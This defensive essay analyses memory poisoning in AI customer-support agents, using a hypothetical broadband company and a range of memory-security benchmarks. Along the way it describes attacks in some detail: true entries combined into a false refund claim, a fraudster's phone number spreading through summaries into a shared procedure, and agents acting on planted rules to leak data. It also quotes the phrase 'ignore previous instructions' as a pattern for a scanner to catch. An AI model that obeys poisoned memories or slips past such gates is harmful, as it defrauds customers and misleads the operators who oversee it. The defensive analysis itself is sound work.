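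An evaluation of individual steps alone could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying, then less worrying, before the attack took effect. A monitor that cleared a customer after one quiet session could therefore lose track of an attack in progress.

The finding is plausible and agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for dormant records, but the article doesn't report detection rates, model names or how many of the 2,614 attacks went undetected. Because all of those runs were attacks, they can't show on their own how often a monitor that follows the whole sequence would flag an honest user.

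### Four true notes and a false entitlement

Suppose Northline gives a full refund if a customer reported a fault in her first month, Northline's equipment caused the fault, and two engineer visits failed to fix it. Over 12 weeks, one customer's chats produce four memory entries.

| Date | Entry | Why it passes alone | What it adds to a refund claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | "Reported slow evening speeds in her first month" | The chat log confirms it | She reported the fault in time |
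| 6 May | "Engineer replaced a faulty Northline socket" | The visit record confirms it | Northline's equipment was at fault |
| 11 June | "Evening speeds still slow after second engineer visit" | The visit record confirms the visit | Two repairs have failed |
| 2 July | "Would rather have a refund than another visit" | She is the authority on her own preferences | She wants the money |

All four entries are true. But the bad socket had only cut off her landline, and the engineer fixed that on the first visit. The second visit was the only one about her slow speeds, and the engineer traced them to her old laptop. An agent that retrieved the four entries together could easily conclude that she was owed a refund. She may have left out what each visit was for to mislead the agent, or she may have just been chatting.

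The gates described so far would let all of this through. ConsistencyGate would find that her messages support each entry, and AM-Sentry's second policy would give each entry a vulnerability of zero because she is the user. Azarafrooz's selection rule would probably drop the messages before any model read them, since broadband customers normally write about slow speeds and engineer visits.

### A gate with a history of earlier writes

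The gate needs a log of its past decisions to detect the combination. Northline could record the customer, source, subject, date and decision for every candidate memory. The log should include rejected and quarantined candidates, because otherwise an attacker could keep rewording a claim until one version got in.

Each way of grouping the log reveals a different attack. Grouping by customer puts the four refund entries together. Grouping by source would show that a dozen accounts had sent the same repair guide, and grouping by subject would show that many new accounts had steered the agent towards one signal booster.

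For refunds, ordinary code could list the conditions and mark those a customer's entries appear to meet. After the 11 June entry, every condition would be marked. The gate would then look up both visits and add their outcomes to the notes: "socket replaced, landline restored" and "slow speeds traced to customer's laptop". It could store her preference for a refund unchanged.

Northline would have to write such a list for every decision it wanted to protect, which may not be worthwhile for refunds. Checking the visit records at the time of payment would stop this refund anyway, though the agent might already have told her she qualified. The history is more useful when the company has no record of the answer, as with the signal booster.

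Forcepoint, a security vendor, proposes giving each memory a risk score, which would help there. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the score would rise when a previously unseen contact or vendor appears. The booster would raise the score, but the refund notes would not.

The log can also mislead the gate. When the agent copies a claim from an old note into a new one, the claim appears in the log twice, much as in Bedrock's summaries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows planted memories through a series of sessions, distinguishes whether the original entry survives from whether it spreads into new ones. Northline's log would need to record which entries the agent read before each write, so that the gate doesn't count repetition as confirmation.

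A customer's clean record is not a good reason to loosen checks. The attack that *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) ranks hardest to detect is one in which an agent behaves well for a long time, builds trust, and only then starts planting false memories. A customer could do the same over many support sessions.

Giving the whole history to a language model creates two further risks. Azarafrooz points out that individually harmless messages can form an instruction to the reviewing model once a monitor joins them into one log. An attacker can also add a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised exercise. Northline could reduce both risks by showing the reviewing model only fields that ordinary code has filled in, such as the subject and outcome of a visit, but this would lose detail.

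### What linking sessions costs

Storage is the smallest burden. The benchmark's 54 scenarios contain about 10.4 million characters in total, or roughly 190 kilobytes each, so a million histories of that size would fit on an ordinary disk. Processing them is a larger burden. Azarafrooz's full-log prompts averaged about 51,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If Northline sent a history that long with each of its 10,000 weekly candidates, the model would have to process over 500 million tokens a week.

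Azarafrooz measured delay only indirectly. Checking all 54 full logs took 267 seconds, or about five seconds each. The software could reuse saved responses, so fresh checks might take longer. On average, only 44% of the selective detector's ordered buffer stayed unchanged from one check to the next, which limits how much earlier processing the model can reuse. Northline could run these checks after the chat, but a customer would notice if the gate held her entry for days while somebody looked up an engineer's visit.

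Neither Azarafrooz nor the article on the 2,614 attacks measured the loss of privacy. Linking sessions requires a record of conversations that a customer may have regarded as separate, and grouping them by subject involves comparing her with strangers. Deleting the log sooner protects her but helps a patient attacker. If Northline's log expired after 45 days, as Fin's conversation summaries do, the entry of 9 April would be gone by 11 June and the list of refund conditions would never be complete. Keeping only the subject, date and ticket number for longer would be a reasonable compromise.

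The benchmark measures false alarms, but none of its harmless scenarios was designed to represent a customer who contacts support often because her line keeps failing. The session judge is more likely to wrongly flag frequent customers like her, because it raises an alarm if any one session looks bad. If it wrongly flagged 1.4% of sessions, it would flag about 3% of honest customers with two chats and about 35% of those with 30.

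The selective detector raised fewer false alarms, but still flagged 3 of the 14 honest scenarios that resembled attacks. If five of 1,000 Northline customers with similar histories were attackers, those rates would mean catching about four of them and flagging about 213 honest customers. The detector raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios of ordinary work, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 20%.

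An alarm should therefore lead to a check of the records rather than a refusal. If a customer really had two failed repairs for the same fault, the visit records would confirm it, and she would not need to know that her frequent calls had triggered a check.

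## Finding and removing a bad memory after it has been admitted

When a records check shows that a stored entry is false, Northline has to remove it without losing the true entries around it. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents manage this.

### From planting to repair

The benchmark has 310 cases, with 113 in code and science, 107 in daily life and 90 in office work. One daily-life case is close to customer support. In an ordinary chat, an attacker plants a rule that a smart-home agent should share device faults, lock and camera details and a network overview with an after-sales group, without asking again. When the homeowner later requests a maintenance summary, the agent sends those details to a simulated outside service.

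In each case, the agent first does an ordinary task that exposes it to the hostile content. If the content ends up in memory, the researchers make two copies of that memory. They use one for a later task in which the content could do harm. With the other, they ask the agent to check the memory against trusted files and remove only what is unsafe. They ran every case on OpenClaw and HERMES, each with four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

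| Stage | Outcome | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The memory system accepted a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| Storage | The hostile rule was in memory afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| Later use | The agent retrieved the rule | 76.1% of all cases |
| Later use | The rule shaped what the agent did | 53.7% of all cases |
| Later use | The intended harm followed | 50.3% of all cases |
| Repair | The rule was gone | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
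| Repair | Every good memory survived | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| Repair | Both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

Out of 100 poisoned memories, the agents would repair about 56 properly. In another 30, they would remove the bad rule but also lose good memories, even though the prompt told them not to clear the store. In the other 14, they would leave the rule in place.

Repair also depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93% of poisoned memories and HERMES repaired 24%. Each combination was tested on each case only once, so small differences are unreliable, but this one is too large to dismiss.

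Northline would probably find repair harder than it was in the benchmark. The benchmark began repair straight after the poisoning, before the rule could spread to other entries. Its prompt also told the agent to look for a problem, whereas in a real support service somebody has to suspect one first.

### Whether agents notice by themselves

*AGENTCANARY* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that received no such prompt. In 104 tasks, the agent's memory already held a harmful rule that tied a plausible phrase to an action such as revealing login details or switching off a security tool. The user's request included the phrase but otherwise looked harmless.

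On average across twelve models, 42% of these tasks ended unsafely. The rate was 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 38.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the results, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. The published rates for three other models don't match any whole number of tasks out of 104, which suggests that they come from smaller samples.

When a harmful instruction came from a web page, email or other outside source, the same models had unsafe outcomes in only 9% of tasks on average. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not matched, but it supports the explanation in *AGENTCANARY* that agents check their own memories less carefully than new text.

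The harms in these tasks were mostly to computer systems, so the rates may not carry over to refunds or repair advice. Even so, Northline shouldn't count on its agent to reject a bad entry that the gate has let in. Northline is more likely to learn of the entry from a customer's complaint or a payment that staff had to reverse. To trace a complaint to a memory, it needs a log of which entries the agent retrieved for each reply.

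### The E17 number after it has spread

Suppose the gate had admitted candidate 5, the fraudster's phone number, instead of quarantining it. Two weeks later, four entries contain the number.

| Entry | Date | Text | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 June | "For fault E17, call this number" | The attached guide |
| B | 2 June | Summary: "Router shows E17. The recommended step is to call this number" | A and the customer's messages |
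| C | 9 June | Shared procedure: "For E17, restart the router, check the cable, then call this number" | B and two other solved tickets |
| D | 15 June | Another customer's file: "Advised to call this number about E17" | C |

If staff delete only A, the shared procedure still sends everyone with fault E17 to the fraudster. The agent could also save the fraudster's number again after using the procedure on another ticket. Staff could find these copies by searching for the digits, but a false repair step would be harder to find because its wording can change with each rewrite.

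In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, after deleting a source, correcting it or making it obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. None of the six systems has a mechanism for withdrawing everything derived from a bad source. Saved procedures are a particular problem. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study, SkillJack, in which 80% of attacks through such procedures persisted after the original poisoned records were deleted.

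Deleting all four entries would also be a mistake, because entry D is a true record of what the agent told a customer, and Northline needs it to work out whom to warn. The agent should stop treating entry D as advice, but staff should keep it.

### What a repair needs

Staff can start by checking where each memory came from. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compares seven ways to clean a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. The test comes from the same paper that proposes the format, but the result makes sense because a false phone number doesn't look suspicious.

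Northline would need finer labels than "trusted" and "untrusted", because deleting everything that came from customers would empty most of its files. If it recorded which upload each entry came from, it could remove only what came from this guide. Provenance helps less when a harmful instruction is part of a true entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure in the *memorywire* test could remove the instruction and keep the fact, so the tool quarantines such entries for a person to review.

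Links between entries show how far the repair must go. Zhao and colleagues treat memory as a network in which a link from u to v means that the agent used u to produce v. If F is the set of bad entries, the repair covers

C(F) = F together with every entry reachable from F along these links

For A, this set contains all four entries in the table. The method withdraws the whole set, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid. An entry returns to use only after it and any rebuilt entries it depends on have passed a check. Northline could rebuild B from the customer's own messages, and could rebuild C as "restart the router, check the cable" from the two other tickets.

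Because rebuilding takes computing time, the method chooses entries that maximise

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

Here, xᵢ is 1 if the method rebuilds entry i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the entry's value, cᵢ is the resources needed to rebuild it, and λ sets how much cᵢ matters. If the new C depends on the new B, the method can choose C only if it also chooses B. In tests, it recovered 91% to 94% as many entries as an attempt to rebuild everything, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

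The method also left no affected entry in use, but that follows from its design and assumes that the links are complete. It shrinks the memory, because after a deletion it rebuilt only 22.4% of the entries it considered for rebuilding on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other.

A deletion removes more memories when the agent had more text in view as it wrote them. LinEra, a deletion method from Lin and colleagues, counts everything in view as a source. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent summarised whole conversations, and 3.8% when it worked on four messages at a time. Northline could therefore lose fewer memories in later deletions by summarising messages in small batches. As with the source labels, its software has to record the links between each memory and its sources before the agent discards the original text.

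If the links are missing, Northline could restore shared memory to a version saved on 1 June. This would remove the number from the procedures, but also every good procedure added since. It could also bring back information that a customer had asked Northline to delete in the meantime. Lin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

L is the part of memory that the agent can use, Mₜ is the current memory, and Mₜ₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀. Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules to the old version. Restoring the old version can't recover money that a customer has already paid to the fraudster.

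Work already in progress may also need repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the wrong name for a button in the business software ServiceNow. Methods that only deleted the poisoned memories still produced a wrong answer, while methods that reran the affected steps produced the right one. If Northline's agent had already drafted an email with the E17 number in it, removing the bad memory would not correct the draft.

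Expiry dates limit the damage from errors that nobody finds. Chen and colleagues give the example of a payment instruction valid until 30 June, which the agent stores without the date and uses to pay an invoice on 13 July. Northline's software should give each new entry the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise the period could start again with each copy, as it could in Bedrock's summaries.

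### How repair changes the gate

A gate can afford to admit more when mistakes are easy to undo. As a rough guide, the expected harm from a candidate is

H = p × n × h

where p is the chance that it is false, n is the number of times the agent will use it before someone removes it or it expires, and h is the harm from each use that Northline can't reverse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that "prefers email" is wrong, the agent uses it three times, and each mistake causes 50p worth of annoyance. The expected harm is 7.5p, so Northline can admit the note and let the customer correct it. At the same 5%, a note that could trigger a £300 refund has an expected harm of £15 after a single use.

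Short lifetimes reduce n, which helps with preferences and temporary facts. They help much less when a single use is enough to cause harm, because an attacker can choose when to come back. The customer with the start-date note asked for her refund 21 days after the date in the note, so a 30-day limit would have left the note in place. In *MEMSECBENCH*, half of all attacks did their harm in the single task that followed. For memories that could lead the agent to send money or expose data, the gate has to stay strict, and there has to be a separate check before the action itself.

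Quarantine keeps n at zero, but only if the agent can't read the held entry by any route, including through the summariser, which could otherwise copy the text into an ordinary summary. Each entry also needs a deadline and a named person or team to decide on it. Northline should discard entries that reach the deadline without a decision, since an attacker could otherwise get a false memory admitted by waiting. At her next contact, the customer can settle some entries, such as a preference the agent only inferred, but technical staff have to settle the E17 number.

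Staff time limits how much the gate can hold. If it quarantined 3% of Northline's 10,000 weekly candidates and staff took two minutes to review each held entry, they would spend ten hours a week on review. An attacker could add to the queue with plausible nonsense, so Northline would need to limit how many held entries one account can create.

### Customers who ask for a correction

A customer who can see her file may be the first to recognise a mistake in it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation, gives her the right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data about her rectified "without undue delay". She can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to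 date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.

Candidate 6, the wrong cancellation date, is a simple case because the account record shows the right month. But Northline has to correct the copies as well as the first entry, or it could easily go on telling the customer that she cancelled in May. In one set of tests by Zhao and colleagues, the six memory systems left between 76.5% and 88.9% of affected items in use after a correction.

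The refund promise in candidate 3 is harder to handle, since the customer may insist it was made while Northline has no record of it. A supplementary statement suits this kind of dispute. The reworded note, which presents the promise as her claim, could serve as one if she approved its wording.

Article 16 covers data about the person who makes the request. The shared E17 procedure doesn't name anyone, so the article would probably give a customer no right to have it corrected. Northline would have to find and repair such entries on its own initiative.

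A correction request is also a write to memory, and an impersonator can make one. "My contact address is wrong, please correct it" is the same case as candidate 4, so it needs the same proof of identity as any other change of address. The words "undue delay" appear to leave time for that check. Northline should also keep the previous version for a limited period in case the real owner objects, stored where staff can restore it but the agent can't read it.

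Viewing the file requires proof of identity too, because it may reveal private details such as a customer's working hours. An impersonator might ask Northline to delete the note about his earlier attempt to change the customer's address, so Northline should record disputed requests in a security log that nobody can edit through the chat.

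## What the cases show about usefulness and contamination

Northline can correct a wrong cancellation date in a minute, but it can't recover a refund that the agent has sent to a stranger. How strict its gate should be depends on how useful a stored memory is to an honest customer and how much harm a false one would do. The table compares the cases so far, with the burden on honest users in the last column.

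| Case | Who supplies the false content | Store it reaches | What the check examines | What it misses | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | An impostor | The account database | Control of the new mailbox | Whether the address matches the account | Under a stricter check, access for owners whose old mailbox is gone |
| Unit 42's travel bot | The author of a web page | Per-user summaries | Nothing; the optional filter was off | An invented heading in the summary | Not measured |
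| *Hidden in Memory* | The author of a document | Per-user memory | Whether the model finds a fact worth saving | Text refined until the model saves it | Little; direct requests to save still worked under a warning |
| MPBench with PromptArmor | The author of outside content | Per-user memory | Signs of injection in incoming text | Over half of plausible facts, precedents and procedures | 1% of harmless inputs |
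| MINJA | Another user | Shared examples | User feedback | False records that the attacker rates as helpful | Not measured |
| Trust score of Sunil and colleagues | Another user | Shared records | The model's rating of its own output | Well-argued false records | Every candidate, with one of two models |
| *No Attacker Needed* | An honest user with different needs | Shared records | One user's conventions in a record | Conventions inside saved code | Records that the gate can't clean safely |
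| A-MAC | The model, through clutter and invention | Per-user memory | Mostly expected usefulness | Lies that look useful | 2.8% of memories worth keeping |
| ConsistencyGate | The model, by misreading | Per-user memory | Support in a source text | Lies recorded accurately | 5% to 48% of true facts from conversations |
| AM-Sentry's checklist | Someone who writes to the owner | Per-user memory | Possible harm and trust in the source | False statements by a trusted user | Slightly less accurate answers on most models |
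| *SAFE-Mem* | Outside content or another user | Per-user or shared memory | Whether the source may decide the matter | A user's lies about her own affairs | 2% of memories that harmless questions would retrieve |
| Combined defence in the July 2026 *MemPoison* | A user, a tool or another agent | The agent's long-term memory | Conflicts, novelty and source | Records that do harm only later | Not measured for honest updates |
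| Azarafrooz's selective detector | One person over many sessions | None; it monitors messages | Messages unlike normal use | Attacks made of ordinary requests | False alarms in 3 of 14 attack-like honest scenarios |

In most of these cases, the attacker is someone other than the person the agent serves, but at Northline the customer may be the attacker. None of these checks does much against a customer who lies about her own dealings with the company.

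### Why the rates can't be ranked

AM-Sentry's checklist admitted 15% of planted memories on three models, and the combined defence in *MemPoison* left 11% of answers corrupted. These figures aren't directly comparable, because many planted memories never change an answer even when they are stored. By the earlier estimate, the checklist alone would let about 9% of attacks succeed.

MINJA's success rate reflects the combined effect of 10 to 15 attack queries, whereas MPBench counts single attacks.

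The attacks also differed in strength. Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker adapt to one of their defences, whereas the attackers in AM-Sentry knew nothing about the gate.

A-MAC's 2.8% false rejection rate and 84% admission rate for attacks come from separate studies, so they don't describe one gate tested on one set of candidates. A fair ranking would test every gate with the same legitimate and malicious candidates, the same underlying model, and attackers who knew how each gate worked. Until someone runs that test, the table is more useful for choosing a check for a particular kind of falsehood than for ranking the gates.

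### When a memory is worth the risk

Let p be the chance that a candidate memory is bad, B the value of storing it if it is good, and C the harm of storing it if it is bad. Rejecting it gains nothing and risks nothing. The gate should therefore admit it when the expected value of storing it is positive:

(1 − p)B − pC > 0

which rearranges to

p < B/(B + C)

Suppose a correct note that a customer prefers email saves her £1 worth of annoyance, and a wrong one causes £1.50 worth before she corrects it. The threshold is then a 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, chance that the note is wrong, so Northline should store it unless it has strong reason to doubt it.

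The benefit of remembering a refund destination (the bank account to which the agent sends money) might also be £1, since the customer doesn't have to retype the details. The harm could be a £300 refund paid to a thief, which lowers the threshold to 1/301, or about 0.33%.

Authentication can bring a candidate below that threshold. Suppose requests to change a refund destination followed the same pattern as the 1,000 address changes in the earlier example. Before confirmation through the old mailbox, 1% of the requests would be fraudulent, too many for Northline to store them. The requests that passed would come from 792 owners and one impostor, so the fraudulent share would fall to 0.13% and Northline could store them. Of the requests that failed, 4.3% would be fraudulent.

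A gate's own score is a poor substitute for p. In Sunil and colleagues' test with Gemini, about two-thirds of the entries with a perfect score were attacks. Northline would have to check samples of admitted memories to learn what its scores meant, and repeat the checks because attackers move to whatever the gate admits most easily.

A gate can also hold a candidate memory for human review. If a review costs K and always reaches the right answer, holding is better than admitting when pC > K, and better than rejecting when (1 − p)B > K. Two minutes of staff time at £30 an hour costs £1, so review can never pay for itself on a memory worth £1. It could be worthwhile for a shared repair that saves 500 customers £2 each, because the repair is worth £1,000 and half an hour of a technician's time would cost £15.

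### What memory is worth to customers

All of these thresholds depend on B, and a brief search found no independent measurement of how memory changes resolution rates or repeat contacts in customer support. Fini sells support agents, and its *Long-term memory* states that there is no published figure for grading a support team and advises companies to use their own logs.

Most of the available numbers come from vendors. Memori Labs' *Intelligent customer support* advertises tickets resolved 60% faster but gives no method. LiveAgent's *What is memory-rich AI* cites a survey in which 83% of customer-experience leaders said that remembered context sharply cuts customers' effort. These leaders buy such systems and may be right, but their answers are opinions rather than measured outcomes.

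Pinecone, a database company, compared its new support agent with its old one. The new agent closed 27 of its 49 assigned tickets without human involvement. It failed to resolve or advance only 6 of them, whereas 159 of the old agent's 403 first responses did nothing for the customer. Pinecone doesn't attribute the improvement to customer memory, and a sample of 49 tickets is small.

The blog post *Agent memory for customer support* reports that, over two weeks on one live system, 34% of returning customers had to repeat information that the agent had forgotten, which added four minutes on average. The post multiplies four minutes by all 200 daily returning customers to get 800 minutes a day, but the total would be 272 minutes if only the 34% lost that time. At £15 an hour, four minutes is worth £1, about the benefit assumed above. However, nobody has verified the post's figures, and it doesn't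 show that memory would have saved all the lost time.

Uncertainty about B matters less for single decisions than for Northline's decision about whether a gate is worth running at all. If B is anywhere from 50p to £2, the threshold for the refund destination is between 0.17% and 0.66%, so unconfirmed changes, at 1%, would still fail, and confirmed ones, at 0.13%, would still pass.

Northline could measure the effect of long-term memory by giving a randomly chosen half of its customers an agent without it. It would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 20% to 18%. Fini's *AI agent memory* suggests tracking how often the agent asks for something the customer has already supplied. That rate would also fall if the agent relied on false memories instead of asking, so Northline should also count how often customers correct the agent.

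### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose a much larger company's agent proposes 100,000 memories a day, 10 of them hostile. Its gate admits 15% of hostile memories and 95% of good ones. On an average day, the gate admits 1.5 hostile memories. It refuses the other 8.5 along with about 5,000 good ones, so fewer than 0.2% of its refusals are attacks.

A reviewer would therefore read nearly 600 refusals to find one attack. At two minutes each, a day's refusals would take 167 hours to read.

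By the expected-cost rule, this gate does more harm than good unless a bad memory costs at least 588 times what a good one is worth. A £300 theft is only 300 times a £1 convenience. But attackers target some kinds of memory more than others. If all ten hostile candidates were among 1,000 changes to contact and payment details, the company could run the gate only on those changes.

| Daily result | Gate on all 100,000 candidates | Gate on 1,000 contact and payment changes |
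|---|---|---|
| Hostile entries admitted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Good memories refused | About 5,000 | About 50 |
| Share of refusals that are attacks | 0.17% | 15% |
| Break-even ratio of C to B | 588 | 5.8 |

The narrower gate gives the same protection with a hundredth of the loss, but only if it covers the places where attacks occur. If only five of the ten attacks were among the contact and payment changes, the other five would enter memory unchecked.

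These figures count every memory that isn't hostile as good, which overstates the agent's accuracy. If the agent misread 1% of messages, it would propose about 1,000 false memories a day, a hundred times the number of attacks. Checking memories against their source messages, as ConsistencyGate does, could be worth doing everywhere for that reason alone, provided that it rejected few true memories.

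### Rules by type of memory

Northline can use the same reasoning to set a rule for each type of memory.

An error in a stored preference does little harm, and the customer is the authority on her own preferences, so Northline should store them freely when she states them in her own session. A stored copy of an order or entitlement adds almost nothing, because the agent can look it up in the system of record. The threshold approaches zero as B does, so even a small risk of error is a reason not to keep the copy.

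Changing a customer's contact or payment details can do serious harm, so Northline should do it only after an identity check that doesn't depend on the new details. Sharing a procedure multiplies both B and C by the number of customers who receive it, but reviewing it takes the same amount of work, so a staff member should approve each shared procedure.

| Candidate | Type | What Northline does | What remains unsettled |
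|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Prefers email" | Preference | Stores it | Whether someone else was using her chat |
| 2. "Replacement router delivered 3 March" | Order | Looks it up when needed | Nothing, if the database is right |
| 3. "Was promised a refund at any time" | Entitlement | Checks her entitlements and stores only the note that she claims a promise | Whether an employee made a promise and didn't record it |
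| 4. "Contact address is now a new one" | Contact detail | Holds it until she passes an identity check | How to help an owner who has lost her old mailbox |
| 5. "For fault E17, call this number" | Shared procedure | Sends it to technical staff, who reject the number | How long a genuine repair would wait |
| 6. "Cancelled in May" | Account history | Looks up the date and finds March | Nothing, if the database is right |

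The rules give a sensible result for all six candidates, but this is weak evidence because the same six helped to shape the rules. The note "Counts her service from 4 March" is a harder test. It describes how a customer wants Northline to read her speed measurements, which sounds like a preference, but it also contains a date that could affect a refund. Northline would need to store the note for a limited purpose and still take the contract date from the account.

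An attacker can also disguise one type of memory as another. For example, "Prefers refunds to go to the account ending 42" is a payment instruction worded as a preference. Ordinary code should therefore check for account numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and sums of money, and apply the strictest rule that fits.

### Objections to the rules

Staff may not have time to approve shared procedures. If Northline's agent proposed 50 a week and each took 15 minutes to review, staff would spend 12.5 hours a week on them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit foundation that publishes security advice, lists deliberately overloading reviewers as a separate threat, because people with too many decisions start to approve them hastily. OWASP advises companies to automate low-risk decisions and have people review high-risk ones. The rules by type do that, but they can't prevent a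 tired technician from approving a bad repair. Northline could keep some proposed procedures out of memory and accept that the agent would have to solve those faults from scratch.

Customers will also have to repeat themselves more often. Someone who can't pass the identity check may have to give her address in every chat. A customer who was promised something that was never recorded will have to argue for it again, although with the stored note she won't have to explain the dispute from the start. The system of record can also be wrong. If an employee entered the wrong delivery date, an agent that always prefers the database will contradict an honest customer every time she calls.

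Many useful facts fit none of the four types. A customer might mention that her router is in the basement, that her son may speak for her, or that she relies on the line for a medical alarm. The safest default is to save a note of what was said, who said it and when, which the agent can mention but not treat as permission.

That default would be wrong for the alarm. Forgetting it could endanger her, while a false note would lead to little more than an unnecessary precaution, so the agent should act on the note at once. A note about the son's authority needs the opposite treatment, because a false one would let a stranger into her account. The expected-cost rule works better than the list of types in both cases, but somebody at Northline has to notice that each case is unusual.

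### OWASP's guidance on memory poisoning

OWASP (2025) launched its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entry ASI06 covering memory and context poisoning. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a personal health-tracking project.

OWASP agrees with much of this approach. Its guidelines call for source attribution, separation between users, quarantine for suspected poisoning, and human review of high-risk actions. The companion guide, *Agentic AI*, describes a hypothetical customer service case in which an attacker plants false refund policies in shared memory and other agents follow them. Under the rules by type, a refund policy would come from the company's records and could never enter memory from a chat.

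The companion guide also advises companies to accept lasting memories only from trusted sources. This is hard to do in customer support, because both the preferences worth keeping and the lies come from customers. The more flexible principle in Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) is to establish intent and provenance before storing anything.

OWASP wants software to scan every new memory for malicious content. Velida suggests a sample scanner that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for mentions of credit cards. None of Northline's six candidates would match, but an honest customer's message saying "my credit card has expired" would.

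A larger tool has a similar limitation. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes OWASP's reference software for ASI06, which can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry. In its benchmark, the software caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 18%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 daily candidate entries, compared with nine real attacks.

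The tool's most useful feature for Northline is probably its list of protected keys, which are named fields that an agent shouldn't change freely. If the list included the contact address and the refund destination, the tool could hold every change to them, whatever the customer had written.

Two of OWASP's guidelines go beyond the rules by type. One is to stop an agent from saving its own output as trusted memory, which would have prevented the fraudster's E17 number from passing from a summary into a shared procedure. The other is to require two factors, such as a provenance score and a human reviewer's tag, before a high-impact memory reaches the model.

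Velida's suggested code doesn't require the human tag for messages less than 24 hours old, and it gives new messages full trust by default, so an impostor who came back the same afternoon would pass. The code also lowers trust with age, so an unverified "prefers email" entry would drop out after about 69 days.

Where the software places a memory also affects how much harm that memory can do. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Installing a project's software could plant hostile text in the agent's memory, which was then loaded into the system prompt. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt. Northline could do the same with customers' notes, which would lower C without deleting any of them.

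### Forcepoint's risk scores

Faizan, in Forcepoint's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes adding up points for warning signs: 30 for phrases such as "remember this" or "from now on", 30 for a contact the organisation hasn't seen before, 40 for a contradiction with existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive category such as banking details. The source's reputation also counts, but Faizan gives no number for it. Forcepoint sells security products, and Faizan gives no error rates for the proposal.

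The scores below leave out source reputation and assume that memory holds the customer's old address and nothing about her cancellation.

| Candidate | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Prefers email" | 0, or 30 | 30 if she wrote "from now on" |
| 2. "Replacement router delivered 3 March" | 0 | No warning sign |
| 3. "Was promised a refund at any time" | 0, or 20 | 20 if Northline treats a promised refund as a payment instruction |
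| 4. "Contact address is now a new one" | 70, or 90 | New contact and contradiction; 20 more if Northline lists contact details as sensitive |
| 5. "For fault E17, call this number" | 30, or 50 | Unknown number; 20 more if it counts as vendor information |
| 6. "Cancelled in May" | 0 | No warning sign |

The score does well on the change of address, which stands out from the other five, but a customer who had really moved would get the same 70 or 90 points. Faizan would hold a contradictory memory until the user confirms it, but at Northline the user in the chat is the impostor, who would confirm it.

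Adding the points also mixes up how likely a memory is to be false with how much damage it could do. An honest "from now on, email me" gets 30 points, while the first bank account entered in an empty file may get only 20. Multiplying probability by harm would give the bank account a much higher score.

Faizan's demonstration code saves everything and scores memories only when the agent reads them. If the customer hadn't confirmed a note worded "Contact by email", it would score 50, which is enough for the agent to refuse to use it. Faizan describes the code as a proof of concept, so this shows only that the word list needs work.

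Northline could still use the points to decide which held memories staff should examine first. A poor score would then delay a good memory instead of deleting it.
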